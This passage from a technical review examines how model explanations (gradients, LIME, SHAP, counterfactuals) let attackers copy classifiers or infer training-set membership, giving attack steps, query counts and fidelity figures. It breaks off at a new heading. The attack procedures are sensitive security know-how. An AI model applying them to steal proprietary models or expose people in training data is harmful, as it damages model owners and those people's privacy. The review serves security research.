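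Within these limits, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − δ using O(h log(h/δ)) queries. For a fixed chance of failure, the number of queries grows roughly as h log h, regardless of the number of input features, d. No method could do much better, because the network has dh + h parameters and each gradient supplies only d numbers. An ordinary prediction supplies one number, so an attacker without gradients needs Ω(dh) queries, meaning at least a constant multiple of dh. Gradients therefore reduce the number of queries by a factor of roughly d, which is 3 for the credit model and 784 for images in the MNIST digit dataset.

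An attacker who has only predictions can still use the same algorithm. Milli and colleagues estimate each gradient by changing one feature at a time by a tiny amount, which raises the total to O(dh log(h/δ)) predictions. These estimates require very precise outputs, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) points out that when a model computes with 16-bit numbers, rounding noise hides the tiny differences between outputs. An attacker who gets the gradient directly from the service would avoid this problem, so explanations may help the attacker more in practice than the factor of d suggests.

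### Tests on image classifiers

Milli and colleagues also tried a cruder attack that works on any network a computer can differentiate. The attacker trains a copy to match both the target's predictions and its gradients, by minimising

‖∇f(x) − ∇f̂(x)‖² + λ × (difference between the predictions)

where f̂ is the copy and λ sets the balance between the two goals. For comparison, they trained copies on the predictions alone. The attacker had up to 10,000 images from the same dataset as the target's training images, but no labels for them.

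| Dataset and target | Reduction in queries from adding gradients |
|---|---|
| MNIST, one-layer network | about 1,000 times |
| MNIST, two-layer network | about 100 times |
| MNIST, convolutional network | about 100 times |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | at least 100 times |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 and ResNet-18 | about 10 times |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across a whole image. On MNIST, the copy of the convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 prediction queries. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, copying the same type of network took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 prediction queries. The advantage of gradients shrank as the target became more complex, and for the two largest convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, the comparison covered only the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy.

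These figures count requests, but a request that returns a gradient provides far more numbers than one that returns a prediction. The one-layer MNIST network is an extreme case. It has 784 weights for each of its ten classes, so a single request could reveal it only if the service returned a gradient for every class. A service that explained only the predicted class would reveal much less. The researchers also measured how often the copy classified images correctly rather than how often it agreed with the target, and an accurate copy can still make different mistakes from the original.

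SmoothGrad's averaging gave practically no protection, even with settings chosen to produce the clearest saliency maps. Not knowing the target's architecture hindered the attacker more. Gradients still cut the number of queries by a factor of 100 when the attacker used a two-layer model to copy a one-layer target, but initially by only a factor of 10 when a one-layer model copied a two-layer target. They also cut queries by a factor of 10 when the attacker used VGG11 to copy ResNet-18, but helped very little in the reverse case.

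Gradients helped most when the attacker had no suitable images. With random noise as queries, a copy of the MNIST convolutional network reached 84% accuracy from 10 gradients but only 71% from 10,000 predictions. On CIFAR-10, a copy reached 50% from 10 gradients and 11% from 10,000 predictions, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Predictions on noise probably reveal little about how the target classifies real photographs, whereas a gradient still shows how the target's output responds to every pixel.

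Milli and colleagues attacked networks they had trained themselves, not a commercial service, and wrote of "a hypothetical explanation API". Google's and Amazon's explanation services return Shapley values or integrated gradients rather than plain gradients, so a caller could have done less with those products than these experiments suggest, unless the model was linear.

### Extraction without any data

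*MEGEX* (2021) tests an attacker who has no images at all and trains a second neural network, called a generator, to invent them. The generator looks for inputs on which the copy and the target disagree, and the copy then learns from the target's answers. Improving the generator requires knowing how the disagreement ℓ changes with each pixel:

∇ₓℓ = (∂ℓ/∂f̂) × ∇f̂(x) + (∂ℓ/∂f) × ∇f(x)

The attacker can calculate everything here except ∇f(x), the target's gradient. An older attack, data-free model extraction, estimates it from extra predictions, while *MEGEX* takes it from the explanation.

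According to Oksuz and colleagues, who cite the later published version, the gradient attack's copy reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries, while the older attack needed 20 million to reach that accuracy. With 20 million queries, the gradient attack reached 91.61%. At the minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions that Tramèr and colleagues recorded for Google in 2016, 2.5 million queries would cost $1,250 and 20 million would cost $10,000.

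The researchers ran the older attack themselves for this comparison, so the eightfold saving depends on how well they reproduced it.

Processed gradients helped the attacker less than raw ones. Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022) tested SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 in *MEGEX*, a follow-up paper with the same short title. The copies reached about 60% accuracy when SmoothGrad averaged over 25 noisy images, and about 40% when it averaged over 10 or when the attacker used integrated gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, SmoothGrad worked about as well as the raw gradient. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, even a generator that had learned nothing did about as well as the others, so that dataset is a poor test of the value of explanations.

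The two attacks use the gradient differently, which may explain why SmoothGrad affected this one but not the earlier one. Milli and colleagues had real images and used gradients as an extra training signal for the copy. The attack without data depends on gradients to choose its queries, so an error in the gradient can lead the generator to produce the wrong images.

The result for integrated gradients is less certain. Miura and colleagues tried to recover the plain gradient by requesting explanations for an image x and for a slightly brighter version, (1 + α)x, with a black image as the baseline. Both explanations average the gradient along the same line, so their difference depends only on the last short stretch, near x. For a small α,

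[IGᵢ((1 + α)x) − IGᵢ(x)] / α ≈ xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

and the attacker still has to divide by xᵢ. The algorithm in the paper omits this division. It also sets α to 10⁻⁸, a change too small to register in the 32-bit arithmetic that is standard for neural networks. If the researchers' code did the same, the experiment understates what integrated gradients reveal.

Miura and colleagues give a different reason, which may also be right: in a deep network, the regions with a constant gradient are so small that even a tiny step can cross into another. Their earlier work had recovered gradients this way for networks of up to four layers. Oksuz and colleagues report that the later version of *MEGEX* did find integrated gradients useful on Fashion-MNIST, but less effective on CIFAR-10.

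### Matching other explanations

An attacker can also train a copy to reproduce explanations that are not gradients. In the controlled comparison by Yan and colleagues, which tested four attribution methods, this raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.53 points on Fashion-MNIST and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph, besides the gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* (2023), from the same group, applied the idea to invented images, with explanations from LIME or from Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that mattered. The attack beat two older ones on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and adding simple noise to the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 points. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) extended the approach to networks that classify graphs, such as diagrams of molecules, and found that explanations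 helped most when the attacker could send few queries. These gains are much smaller than the savings from raw gradients, perhaps because a heat map of important regions gives little information about how the output would change.

### Deeper networks

Milli and colleagues left open whether their exact attack extends beyond one hidden layer, but part of the idea does. In a deeper ReLU network, the gradients still jump when a unit switches on or off. If the network has several outputs, the jump combines the unit's response to each input feature with each output's response to the unit. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) uses such jumps to recover a unit's weights along with information about later layers. After the first hidden layer, a unit's response to the input also depends on the weights of earlier layers, so an attacker has to recover those first.

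Most of the recent work on deeper networks estimates what it needs from predictions instead of explanations. In the best-documented example, *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) extracted networks with eight hidden layers. Earlier attacks of the same type had stalled after the third layer, partly because they misattributed signals from later layers to the layer under attack.

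The networks had only eight units per layer. The MNIST version had about 6,800 parameters, and attacking it took about 300 million queries and just under two hours. The attack recovered 99.68% of the weights that affect the output, but the weights it missed affect the output for about a quarter of inputs. On the other three quarters, the copy's output was within 0.003% of the target's. With 16 units per layer, the attack failed at the seventh layer.

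The attacker in these experiments knows the architecture, can send any input and sees the raw output in 64-bit precision. A service that rounds its scores would not provide that precision. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) presents an attack that uses only the predicted class. On a network with four hidden layers of 64 units, it recovered the first two layers and 26 units of the third.

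*Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* targets one block of a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Because rounding spoils gradient estimates, the attack collects ordinary inputs and outputs for the block's ReLU layer and fits a wider ReLU network to them. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) works layer by layer to recover networks built from polynomials, estimating gradients from predictions. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) notes that exact recovery becomes harder as networks get deeper and works less well on networks whose units, unlike ReLUs, are not piecewise linear.

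An API that returned exact gradients would remove the need to estimate them, which would save many queries. Milli and colleagues asked whether a network with k layers of h units could be learned from roughly k × h gradient queries, ignoring logarithmic factors and computing time. Liu and colleagues needed 300 million predictions to recover an MNIST network for which k × h is 64.

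## Copying tabular models with LIME and SHAP

Gradient attacks do not work on a decision tree, because its output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. Many models that classify rows of a table, such as records of loan applicants or patients, are decision trees or other simple classifiers, and their explanations usually come from LIME or SHAP. In *AUTOLYCUS*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023) argued that an attacker can use these explanations to copy such models with few queries. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the attack and found that an attacker with a little data could usually do as well without explanations.

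Unlike the simple version in the credit example, LIME by default divides each numerical feature in a table into ranges, called bins, and gives a weight to the bin that contains the applicant's value. Instead of a slope, a lender's service might return "income between 35 and 50: −12", where 35 and 50 are the bin edges. SHAP returns one number per feature, without bin edges.

### The AUTOLYCUS attack

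The attacker sends records to the service and gets back a predicted class and an explanation, without probabilities. Oksuz and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the type of model, the names of the classes and the range of each feature, and has at least one example record per class. The attack works as follows:

1. Send a record to the service and save the predicted class.
2. Find the k features with the largest scores in the explanation. In most of the experiments, k was 3.
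3. Make new records by changing those features. With LIME, move the feature just past a bin edge. With SHAP, add or subtract a fixed step.
4. Put the new records in a queue and repeat the process with the next one until the query budget runs out. Stop collecting records for any class that already has enough, so that common classes don't crowd out rare ones.
5. Train a copy on all the records and the target's answers.

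In one example, a model that recommends crops based on soil and weather recommended oranges for a field with a humidity of 91.71, and LIME ranked humidity, potassium and phosphorus highest. Humidity had a bin edge at 88.50, so the attacker's next query lowered humidity to 88.49 and left everything else unchanged. With SHAP and a step of 10, the attacker would raise potassium from 9 to 19. Lowering it would give −1, which is impossible, so the attack discards that record.

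The size of a SHAP step matters a lot because the explanation doesn't indicate how far to move. Oksuz and colleagues suggest about one standard deviation of the feature, which the attacker estimates from other data. They gave the SHAP attack five starting records per class and the LIME attack only one, to compensate for SHAP's missing edges.

They tested the attack on six public datasets.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | Features | Classes | Type of feature |
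|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Species of flower | 150 | 4 | 3 | Continuous |
| Crop | Best crop for a field | 1,700 | 7 | 17 | Continuous |
| Breast Cancer | Malignant or benign tumour | 569 | 30 | 2 | Continuous |
| Adult Income | Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 14 | 2 | Mixed |
| Nursery | Priority of a nursery-school application | 12,960 | 8 | 3 | Categorical |
| Mushroom | Edible or poisonous | 8,124 | 22 | 2 | Categorical |

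The target models were decision trees, random forests (groups of trees that vote), logistic regression, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. K-nearest neighbours gives a record the most common class among the training records most similar to it. The largest query budget was 100 for the small datasets and 1,000 for the larger ones.

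With 1,000 queries and LIME, copies of the Crop logistic regression and the Mushroom decision tree agreed with their targets on nearly every test record. On Nursery, average fidelity was about 91% with LIME and 81% with SHAP. On Mushroom, SHAP attacks on most model types did little better than a copy trained only on the starting records. The paper also compares its best results with earlier attacks that produced exact copies without explanations.

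| Dataset and model | AUTOLYCUS queries | AUTOLYCUS fidelity | Queries in earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, decision tree | 10 | 100% | 246 and 361 |
| Iris, logistic regression | 100 | 100% | 644 |
| Breast Cancer, logistic regression | 100 | 99.2% | not reported |
| Adult Income, logistic regression | 1,000 | 99.8% | 1,485 |
| Adult Income, decision tree | 1,000 | 93.7% | 18,323 and 244,188 |

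These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem that explanations reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Building a tree that agrees with the target on 93.7% of records is much easier than copying the target exactly. For Breast Cancer, the researchers guessed that the older attack would need at least 644 queries and reported a 6.4-fold saving, but Oksuz and colleagues concede in their 2026 review that no direct ratio can be established. An attacker who saw precise probabilities could solve for the Breast Cancer model's 30 weights and constant with 31 queries. AUTOLYCUS uses class labels rather than probabilities, which makes its task harder, so the query counts don't isolate the effect of the explanations.

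The paper also omits the most useful comparison, the same attack without explanations. Its baseline sends no queries at all. One experiment hints at what that comparison would show. When the researchers added random noise to LIME's bin edges on the Crop data, the copies got slightly better, which they attributed to more varied queries. If the exact edge positions had revealed something important about the model, the noise should have made the copies worse.

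AUTOLYCUS failed on images. LIME and SHAP gave individual pixels roughly equal scores, so the ranking was no help in choosing which pixel to change. The attack also changes only a few features at a time, while an image classifier responds to groups of pixels. On tabular data, the attack worked against some small neural networks. It matched one trained on the Breast Cancer dataset with 100 queries, but with LIME explanations it made little progress on the Mushroom dataset, however many queries it sent.

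### Testing the ranking and the edges separately

AUTOLYCUS uses an explanation's feature ranking to choose which features to change and its bin edges to choose the new values. Magara and colleagues separated these two uses. They kept five of the datasets and replaced Iris with Pendigits, which describes handwritten digits by 16 pen measurements. They used the same five types of model, for a total of 30 dataset-model pairs.

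For these tests, Magara and colleagues retrained each target on ten different splits of the data and averaged the fidelity of the attacker's copies. They say the original study reported the best copy, chosen on the same records used to measure fidelity, which would make the attack look stronger than it was.

| Information from the service | Alternative | Average difference in fidelity, in points | 95% interval |
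|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP ranking | Random features | −0.16 | −1.77 to +1.35 |
| LIME ranking | Random features | −0.64 | −2.53 to +1.18 |
| LIME bin edges | Steps from the current value | +6.66 | +2.70 to +11.14 |

On average, choosing features at random worked as well as choosing the explanation's highest-ranked features. A likely reason is that a copy must also learn how the less important features affect the target's output, and an attacker who always follows the ranking rarely changes those features. The original study's results on Adult Income were similar. The copy's fidelity never exceeded 77% when the attacker changed only the top feature, but it reached 95% when the attacker changed the top five.

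The effect on individual targets varied widely around the average. On Mushroom, the SHAP ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for the decision tree and 6.9 for the random forest, but lowered it by 11.2 points for logistic regression. LIME's ranking also raised fidelity for both tree models, by 5.3 and 7.7 points. Magara and colleagues found no general rule for predicting which targets would benefit, so an attacker could not know beforehand whether to follow the ranking.

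Bin edges had a clearer effect. They raised fidelity by 15 to 41 points on Crop, depending on the model, and by 8 to 19 points for three of the five models on Pendigits. The gain was statistically reliable in 12 of the 30 pairs. Fidelity fell for a few targets, including logistic regression on Breast Cancer, where it dropped by 10.2 points. But fidelity on that dataset is measured on only 85 test records, so each disagreement changes it by 1.18 points.

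The gain on Crop may be large partly because the attack that used bin edges was compared with a weak alternative, which changed each feature by one unit from its current value. One millimetre hardly matters for a field with 101 millimetres of rain, and the nearest bin edge may be tens of millimetres away. The experiment shows that using edges works better than taking tiny steps, but larger steps might have reduced the difference.

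### Why the edges are not secrets of the model

According to its documentation, LIME divides continuous features at their quartiles by default. Suppose a quarter of the incomes in the lender's background records are below 35, half are below 50 and three-quarters are below 70. The edges are then 35, 50 and 70, and an applicant with an income of 40 falls between 35 and 50.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the full procedure. LIME calculates the quartiles of the training data, which become the bin edges, before it queries the model. It then generates artificial records, notes whether each value falls in the same bin as the applicant's, and fits a weight to each yes-or-no answer. If the lender doubled the deduction for missed payments, the weights would change but the bin edges would stay at 35, 50 and 70.

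Each edge is a quartile, a boundary between quarters of the lender's records, and need not be near the point where the model changes its decision, although Oksuz and colleagues call the edges "decision boundaries". Someone with a sample from the same population can estimate the quartiles without contacting the lender. In simulations in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), quartiles calculated from 500 records were very close to the true ones.

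Magara and colleagues tested this on the 12 pairs where edges had reliably helped. They ran the same attack with the service's edges, which came from the target's training data, and with edges the attacker calculated from a separate tenth of the dataset. The service's edges did 0.71 points worse on average (95% interval −1.51 to +0.01), so they had no consistent advantage.

| Dataset and model | Gain from the service's edges | Gain from the attacker's edges | Gain from edges based on one record per class |
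|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, logistic regression | 40.9 | 41.9 | 40.7 |
| Crop, decision tree | 38.0 | 36.8 | 38.2 |
| Crop, k-nearest neighbours | 15.2 | 17.7 | 10.9 |
| Pendigits, logistic regression | 18.6 | 20.1 | 12.9 |
| Pendigits, decision tree | 10.1 | 13.5 | 9.3 |

The gains are in percentage points over the attack without edges. The last column shows how little data the attacker needs. On Crop, one record for each of the 17 crops gave logistic regression and the decision tree almost the full benefit. Pendigits needed more data, perhaps because it has 16 features to divide and only 10 classes to supply starting records.

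Using the service's edges instead of edges the attacker calculated helped more when the attacker's data left out many classes. When the attacker had records for only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 digits, the service's edges did better in all eight pairs tested, by 5.41 points on average. With 11 crops or 7 digits, the average advantage was 1.18 points. Even with only 6 crops or 4 digits, attackers who calculated their own edges did 20.4 points better than attackers who used no edges.

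Missing classes hurt the attack mainly by removing starting records. Losing those records lowered fidelity by 20.2 points, while calculating the edges from the smaller set of classes lowered it by only 1.3.

LIME also offers an "entropy" setting, which uses class labels to choose the bin edges, so the edges could in principle reveal more about the decision. Magara and colleagues imitated these edges using two records per class, labelled with the target's predictions. Across the seven pairs in which entropy edges had helped, results with the service's edges ranged from 2.7 points worse to 3.7 points better than with the attacker's imitations, and neither was consistently better.

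### An attack that asks for no explanations

The CUTPURSE attack combines these home-made edges with two older techniques for choosing queries. AUTOLYCUS starts from a few records and makes small changes to them, so it may never reach distant parts of the table. CUTPURSE also creates up to 15 varied records by mixing and altering the starting ones. It sends them all to the target but explores further only from those the target classifies with a probability above 0.8.

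CUTPURSE also searches for where the model's decision changes. For a lender, the attacker would take one applicant whom the model approves and one whom it refuses, alter some of the approved applicant's features, and query the point halfway between the altered record and the refused applicant. The answer shows which half to search next, and after eight rounds the remaining stretch is 1/256 of its original length. CUTPURSE does this for up to ten pairs of records and keeps every answer as training data for the copy. It uses its remaining queries to change randomly chosen features to values just beyond the attacker's own bin edges.

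Magara and colleagues compared five versions with the same maximum number of queries. The figures below are average fidelities.

| Attack | Four datasets with continuous features | Two categorical datasets | All 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, no edges | 63.9% | 78.6% | 68.8% |
| Service's ranking, no edges | 63.3% | 82.4% | 69.6% |
| AUTOLYCUS, with the service's ranking and edges | 72.7% | 83.6% | 76.3% |
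| Random features, attacker's own edges | 73.7% | 82.8% | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE | 79.6% | 81.1% | 80.1% |

The estimate of marginal leakage depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Compared with an attacker who uses random features and no edges, the explanations seem to add 7.5 points. But that attacker already has records from which to calculate quartiles. Compared with an attacker who does so, the explanations add −0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Both attackers have the same background knowledge K and differ only in how they use it.

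A lender that withheld the bin edges would weaken AUTOLYCUS, whose fidelity on the Crop logistic regression fell from 80.4% to 39.5% without them. But an attacker who chose their own edges reached 82.3% without any explanations, and CUTPURSE reached 91.6%. On the four datasets with continuous features, CUTPURSE beat AUTOLYCUS by an average of 16.3 points when AUTOLYCUS lacked the service's edges and by 6.9 points when it had them.

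CUTPURSE's lead over AUTOLYCUS comes from better queries and doesn't measure what the explanations reveal. Part of the lead comes from step size, since CUTPURSE scaled its steps to each feature and AUTOLYCUS moved one unit past an edge. The lead was 5.5 points when both used scaled steps and 4.0 points when both used unit steps.

CUTPURSE did worse than AUTOLYCUS on categorical data, by 2.5 points on average. Its largest shortfall was on the Nursery k-nearest-neighbours model, where it reached 71.0% and AUTOLYCUS reached 81.5%. The researchers had coded categories as whole numbers, so quartiles of those codes mean little. If brown is 1, red is 2 and white is 3, a quartile boundary between 1 and 2 depends on the order in which someone listed the colours.

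On the same Nursery model, LIME's ranking without any edges raised fidelity from 69.0% to 80.5%. Explanations can therefore help an attacker against particular categorical targets, even though the ranking did not help on average.

CUTPURSE also needs a reasonable number of queries. With a budget of 100, it can spend 55 on varied records and boundary searches. At that budget, it sometimes did worse than AUTOLYCUS, even when AUTOLYCUS had no edges. In Magara and colleagues' plotted examples, it had caught up by 250 queries. A tight query limit may therefore hinder CUTPURSE more than withholding edges does.

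These query counts exclude the model runs needed to produce each explanation, because the explanation arrives with the prediction. LIME by default runs the model on 5,000 altered records per explanation, so answering 1,000 requests would take about five million runs. AUTOLYCUS uses only the feature ranking those runs produce.

### How far the result extends

The experiments cover default LIME and SHAP settings and five types of tabular classifier, but not neural networks or tables with hundreds of features. The attacker always had some records from the same kind of data as the target's, sometimes only one per class, and trained the copy as the same type of model as the target. A rival lender could probably meet both conditions, since it has its own applicants and can try several types of model. An outsider with no relevant data might benefit more from the service's edges.

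CUTPURSE also receives a probability for each class, which it uses to select varied records. AUTOLYCUS was originally meant for services that return only a label. An attacker on a label-only service could still calculate quartiles and search between two records, but would need another way to select varied records.

An attacker who can see precise probabilities needs neither attack to copy a logistic regression model. The Crop model has seven features, so eight well-chosen queries would be enough to solve for all the weights and constants in the standard multi-class version. CUTPURSE used up to 1,000 queries, and its copy still gave a different prediction from the target on 8.4% of records. Its results on logistic regression are a fair test of how much the explanations contribute to AUTOLYCUS, but an attacker could do far better.

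This is consistent with recovering models from gradients, because a gradient contains far more information than a ranking. For the credit model, the gradient (2, −40, 0) gives the size and sign of every weight. Three features can be ranked in only six ways, and many other lenders' models would also produce the ranking "missed payments, income, age". Gradients also show which way to change an input, while rankings and quartiles do not.

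LIME and SHAP scores also contain more information than AUTOLYCUS uses. The SHAP values of a linear model reveal its weights, as the credit example showed, and Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's score for each feature of such a model is proportional to the feature's weight. Magara and colleagues tested the scores only for choosing features, and they leave open whether the size of the scores could also help an attacker, for example in deciding how far to change a feature's value.

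### Counterfactuals

Unlike a bin edge, a counterfactual gives an attacker a record that the model is known to classify differently and that usually lies near the decision boundary. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained copies of a small neural network on ordinary records together with the counterfactual for each. On Adult Income, 1,000 queries produced a copy with about 93% fidelity, even though the attacker knew only the separate distribution of each feature. Fidelity was about 94% with realistic records and 84% to 86% with records drawn at random from the whole range of possible values. A copy trained on 8,059 predictions without counterfactuals reached only 81%, but it may have learned almost nothing, because its accuracy of 76% is about what a model would score by predicting a low income for everyone. Counterfactuals give the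 copy equal numbers of both classes, which would prevent this failure, but an attacker could get some of the same benefit by balancing the training data.

Later attacks use the geometry of counterfactuals more directly. If the credit model approves scores of 600 or more and the service returns the approved point closest to the applicant in straight-line distance, the changes in income and missed payments have the same ratio as their weights, 1 to −20. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that one such counterfactual is enough to recover a linear classifier's parameters. A realistic counterfactual with a whole number of missed payments would reveal less. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) proves that an attacker can copy a decision tree or random forest so that the copy agrees with the target on every input.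 The attack requires a service that finds the nearest counterfactual within limits set by the attacker. Magara and colleagues say few real services would do this.

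## Telling whose records trained the model

Membership inference harms the people whose records trained a model, whereas copying the model harms its owner. The attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. How much the answer matters depends on what the people in the training data have in common. If a bank trained a model on all its customers, membership reveals only that the person banks there. If a hospital trained a model on diabetic patients to predict who would return within 30 days, membership reveals that the person has diabetes.

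Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, were the first to study in depth whether explanations make it easier to tell whose records trained a model. They cite a successful 2008 membership attack on aggregated genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health and other organisations. They also cite draft guidance on auditing AI from the UK's data-protection regulator, which lists membership inference as a threat.

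### Counting false alarms

Researchers usually test an attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing is 50% accurate. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that average accuracy is a poor measure of the harm to privacy. It compares two imaginary attacks that are both 50.05% accurate. One identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty, exposing them completely, and guesses about everyone else. The other is useless because it has only a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person.

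They recommend reporting two rates instead. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. An attacker can usually lower both by demanding stronger evidence before flagging a record. The most important result is the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is very low, such as 0.1%. Random guessing would find 0.1% of members at that rate.

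Suppose a hospital trained a model on 1,000 patients, and an attacker has records of 100,000 people, including those patients.

| Attack | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy on equal groups | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 80% | 20% | 80% | 800 | 19,800 | 4% |
| Strict | 5% | 0.1% | 52% | 50 | 99 | 34% |

The broad attack looks much better on a balanced test, but almost everyone it flags has no connection to the hospital. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) also pointed out that most of the records an attacker would check in practice belong to non-members. They concluded that the attacks of the time could not combine high accuracy with few false alarms.

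The simplest attack flags records on which the model has a low loss, the error that training reduces. Carlini and colleagues tried it on an image classifier and got an accuracy of 60%, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members. The attack was always right that the 1% of images with the highest loss were non-members, but it was right about only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss, which it labelled members. They then built a stronger attack, LiRA, which trains many models and compares the target's loss on a record with theirs. LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

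Many studies also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Like accuracy, AUC may not show whether the attacker can be sure about anyone in particular.

### Why familiar records get small attributions

Training adjusts a model until it predicts most of its training records with high confidence, which pushes the decision boundary away from them. Far from the boundary, a small change to a record hardly affects the prediction, so the gradient is small.

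Suppose the lender uses a logistic regression with a weight of 0.05 for each thousand of income, −1 for each missed payment and 0 for age. As before, the gradient is p(1 − p) times the weights, where p is the predicted probability of repayment.

| p | p(1 − p) | Attribution of income | Attribution of missed payments | Attribution of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0005 | −0.0099 | 0 |
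| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.012 | −0.24 | 0 |

The attributions of the applicant at 0.99 are about 24 times smaller than those of the applicant at 0.6. They also vary less from feature to feature. Shokri and colleagues measure this by

Var(φ) = Σ (φᵢ − φ̄)²

where φ̄ is the average of the attributions in one explanation. This variance is about 588 times smaller for the first applicant. The attack flags a record x as a member if

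Var(φ(x)) ≤ τ

for some threshold τ. Adding up the sizes of the attributions worked just as well as calculating their variance.

The logistic example also shows the limits of this method. Both explanations contain the same weights multiplied by p(1 − p), so for a given model the variance reveals only the model's confidence, which a caller who sees p already knows. Many people outside the training data are also easy cases, with a p of 0.99.

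The attacker also has to choose the threshold τ. To estimate the worst case, the researchers calculated the best possible threshold from the true membership list, which no real attacker would have. They also tried a realistic method in which the attacker uses similar data to train shadow models that imitate the target. The attacker knows which records trained these models and can therefore choose the threshold that works best on them. With three shadow models, the attack did nearly as well as with the best possible threshold, but the attacker had to know the target's architecture and training settings.

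### Results on six datasets

Purchase contains shopping histories, Texas contains hospital stays, and Hospital contains the records of diabetic patients. The other three datasets are the census and image data that attackers also used to test model extraction. The researchers ran 100 attacks on each of the six datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Gradient attack | Gap attack, for comparison |
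|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 600 | 100 | 100% | 75% | Worked | 62.5% |
| Texas | 6,170 | 100 | 98% | 52% | Worked | 73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 97% | 29% | Failed | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 93% | 53% | Failed | 70% |
| Hospital | 127 | 2 | 64% | 61% | Failed | 51.5% |
| Adult | 14 before encoding | 2 | 85% | 85% | Failed | 50% |

Shokri and colleagues plot the accuracy of their attacks as bars without giving exact figures. The last column instead follows from the two accuracy columns. The gap attack uses no explanation and calls someone a member whenever the model classifies that person correctly. Its accuracy on equal groups is

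½ × (1 + accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data)

This simple rule requires the person's true label and produces many false alarms. On the Purchase dataset, it would flag 75% of non-members as members.

On Adult and Hospital, none of the attacks did better than guessing, even those that used the loss. The models performed about equally well on their training records and on new ones, which left little for an attacker to detect. The image classifiers had memorised much of their training data, but the gradient attack still failed on them because the variance of the gradient differs so much between images that it hides any difference due to membership.

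The researchers also trained a neural network to recognise members from the full list of attributions instead of its variance. It did slightly better than the threshold rule on Purchase and Texas but still performed very poorly on CIFAR-10, Adult and Hospital. Integrated gradients and two other backpropagation methods gave results similar to the plain gradient's, though somewhat weaker.

Two further experiments tested when the attack works. In one, training a model for longer, so that it overfitted more, made the attack more accurate. The other used synthetic data to vary the number of features. With up to about 100 features, the size of the gradient had almost no relationship to membership. A relationship appeared between about 1,000 and 10,000 features and then weakened. With few features, the records are close together, and members and non-members are equally likely to lie near the boundary.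 With more features, the records are far enough apart for the model to treat its training records differently from the rest. With too many, the model fails to learn even the training records. The range in which the attack works also depends on the size of the network.

This suggests that a credit model with 20 features and a large training set is a poor target for this attack, but a hospital model with thousands of yes-or-no codes for diagnoses and procedures could be a good one.

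### What the gradient added

Shokri and colleagues also gave an attack network the explanation, the prediction and the loss together, but it did only as well as with the best of the three alone. They found no evidence that the explanation revealed anything more to an attacker who already had the loss, which can be calculated from the predicted probabilities and the true label.

An attacker who doesn't know the true label can't calculate the loss, but wherever the loss helped identify training records, the predicted probabilities worked nearly as well. The explanation matters most when the service returns only a label, because it then reveals some of the confidence information that the owner meant to withhold.

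The threshold rule and the attack network both failed against SmoothGrad. LIME also seemed safe, but the evidence was thin. Each LIME explanation took a few seconds to compute, so the researchers tested only Purchase and Texas, using models trained on just 1,000 records. The LIME attack did no better than guessing on either dataset. In this smaller experiment, the gradient attack also failed on Purchase, so LIME's result there proves little. The Texas result is more informative because the gradient attack worked there.

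Shokri and colleagues suspected that methods like LIME resist membership inference because they query the model with artificial records unlike anything in its training data. They considered this a flaw, arguing that if a model has memorised a person's record, a faithful explanation of its prediction should reflect that.

They also attacked explanations that return the training records with the most influence on a prediction. A training record often strongly influences its own prediction, so the explanation may include that record. If it does, the attacker knows for certain that the record was in the training data. By choosing queries carefully, the researchers recovered almost the entire training set for some datasets with many features. Unusual records tend to have more influence, which put members of minorities at particular risk.

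### Blotting out the pixels that matter

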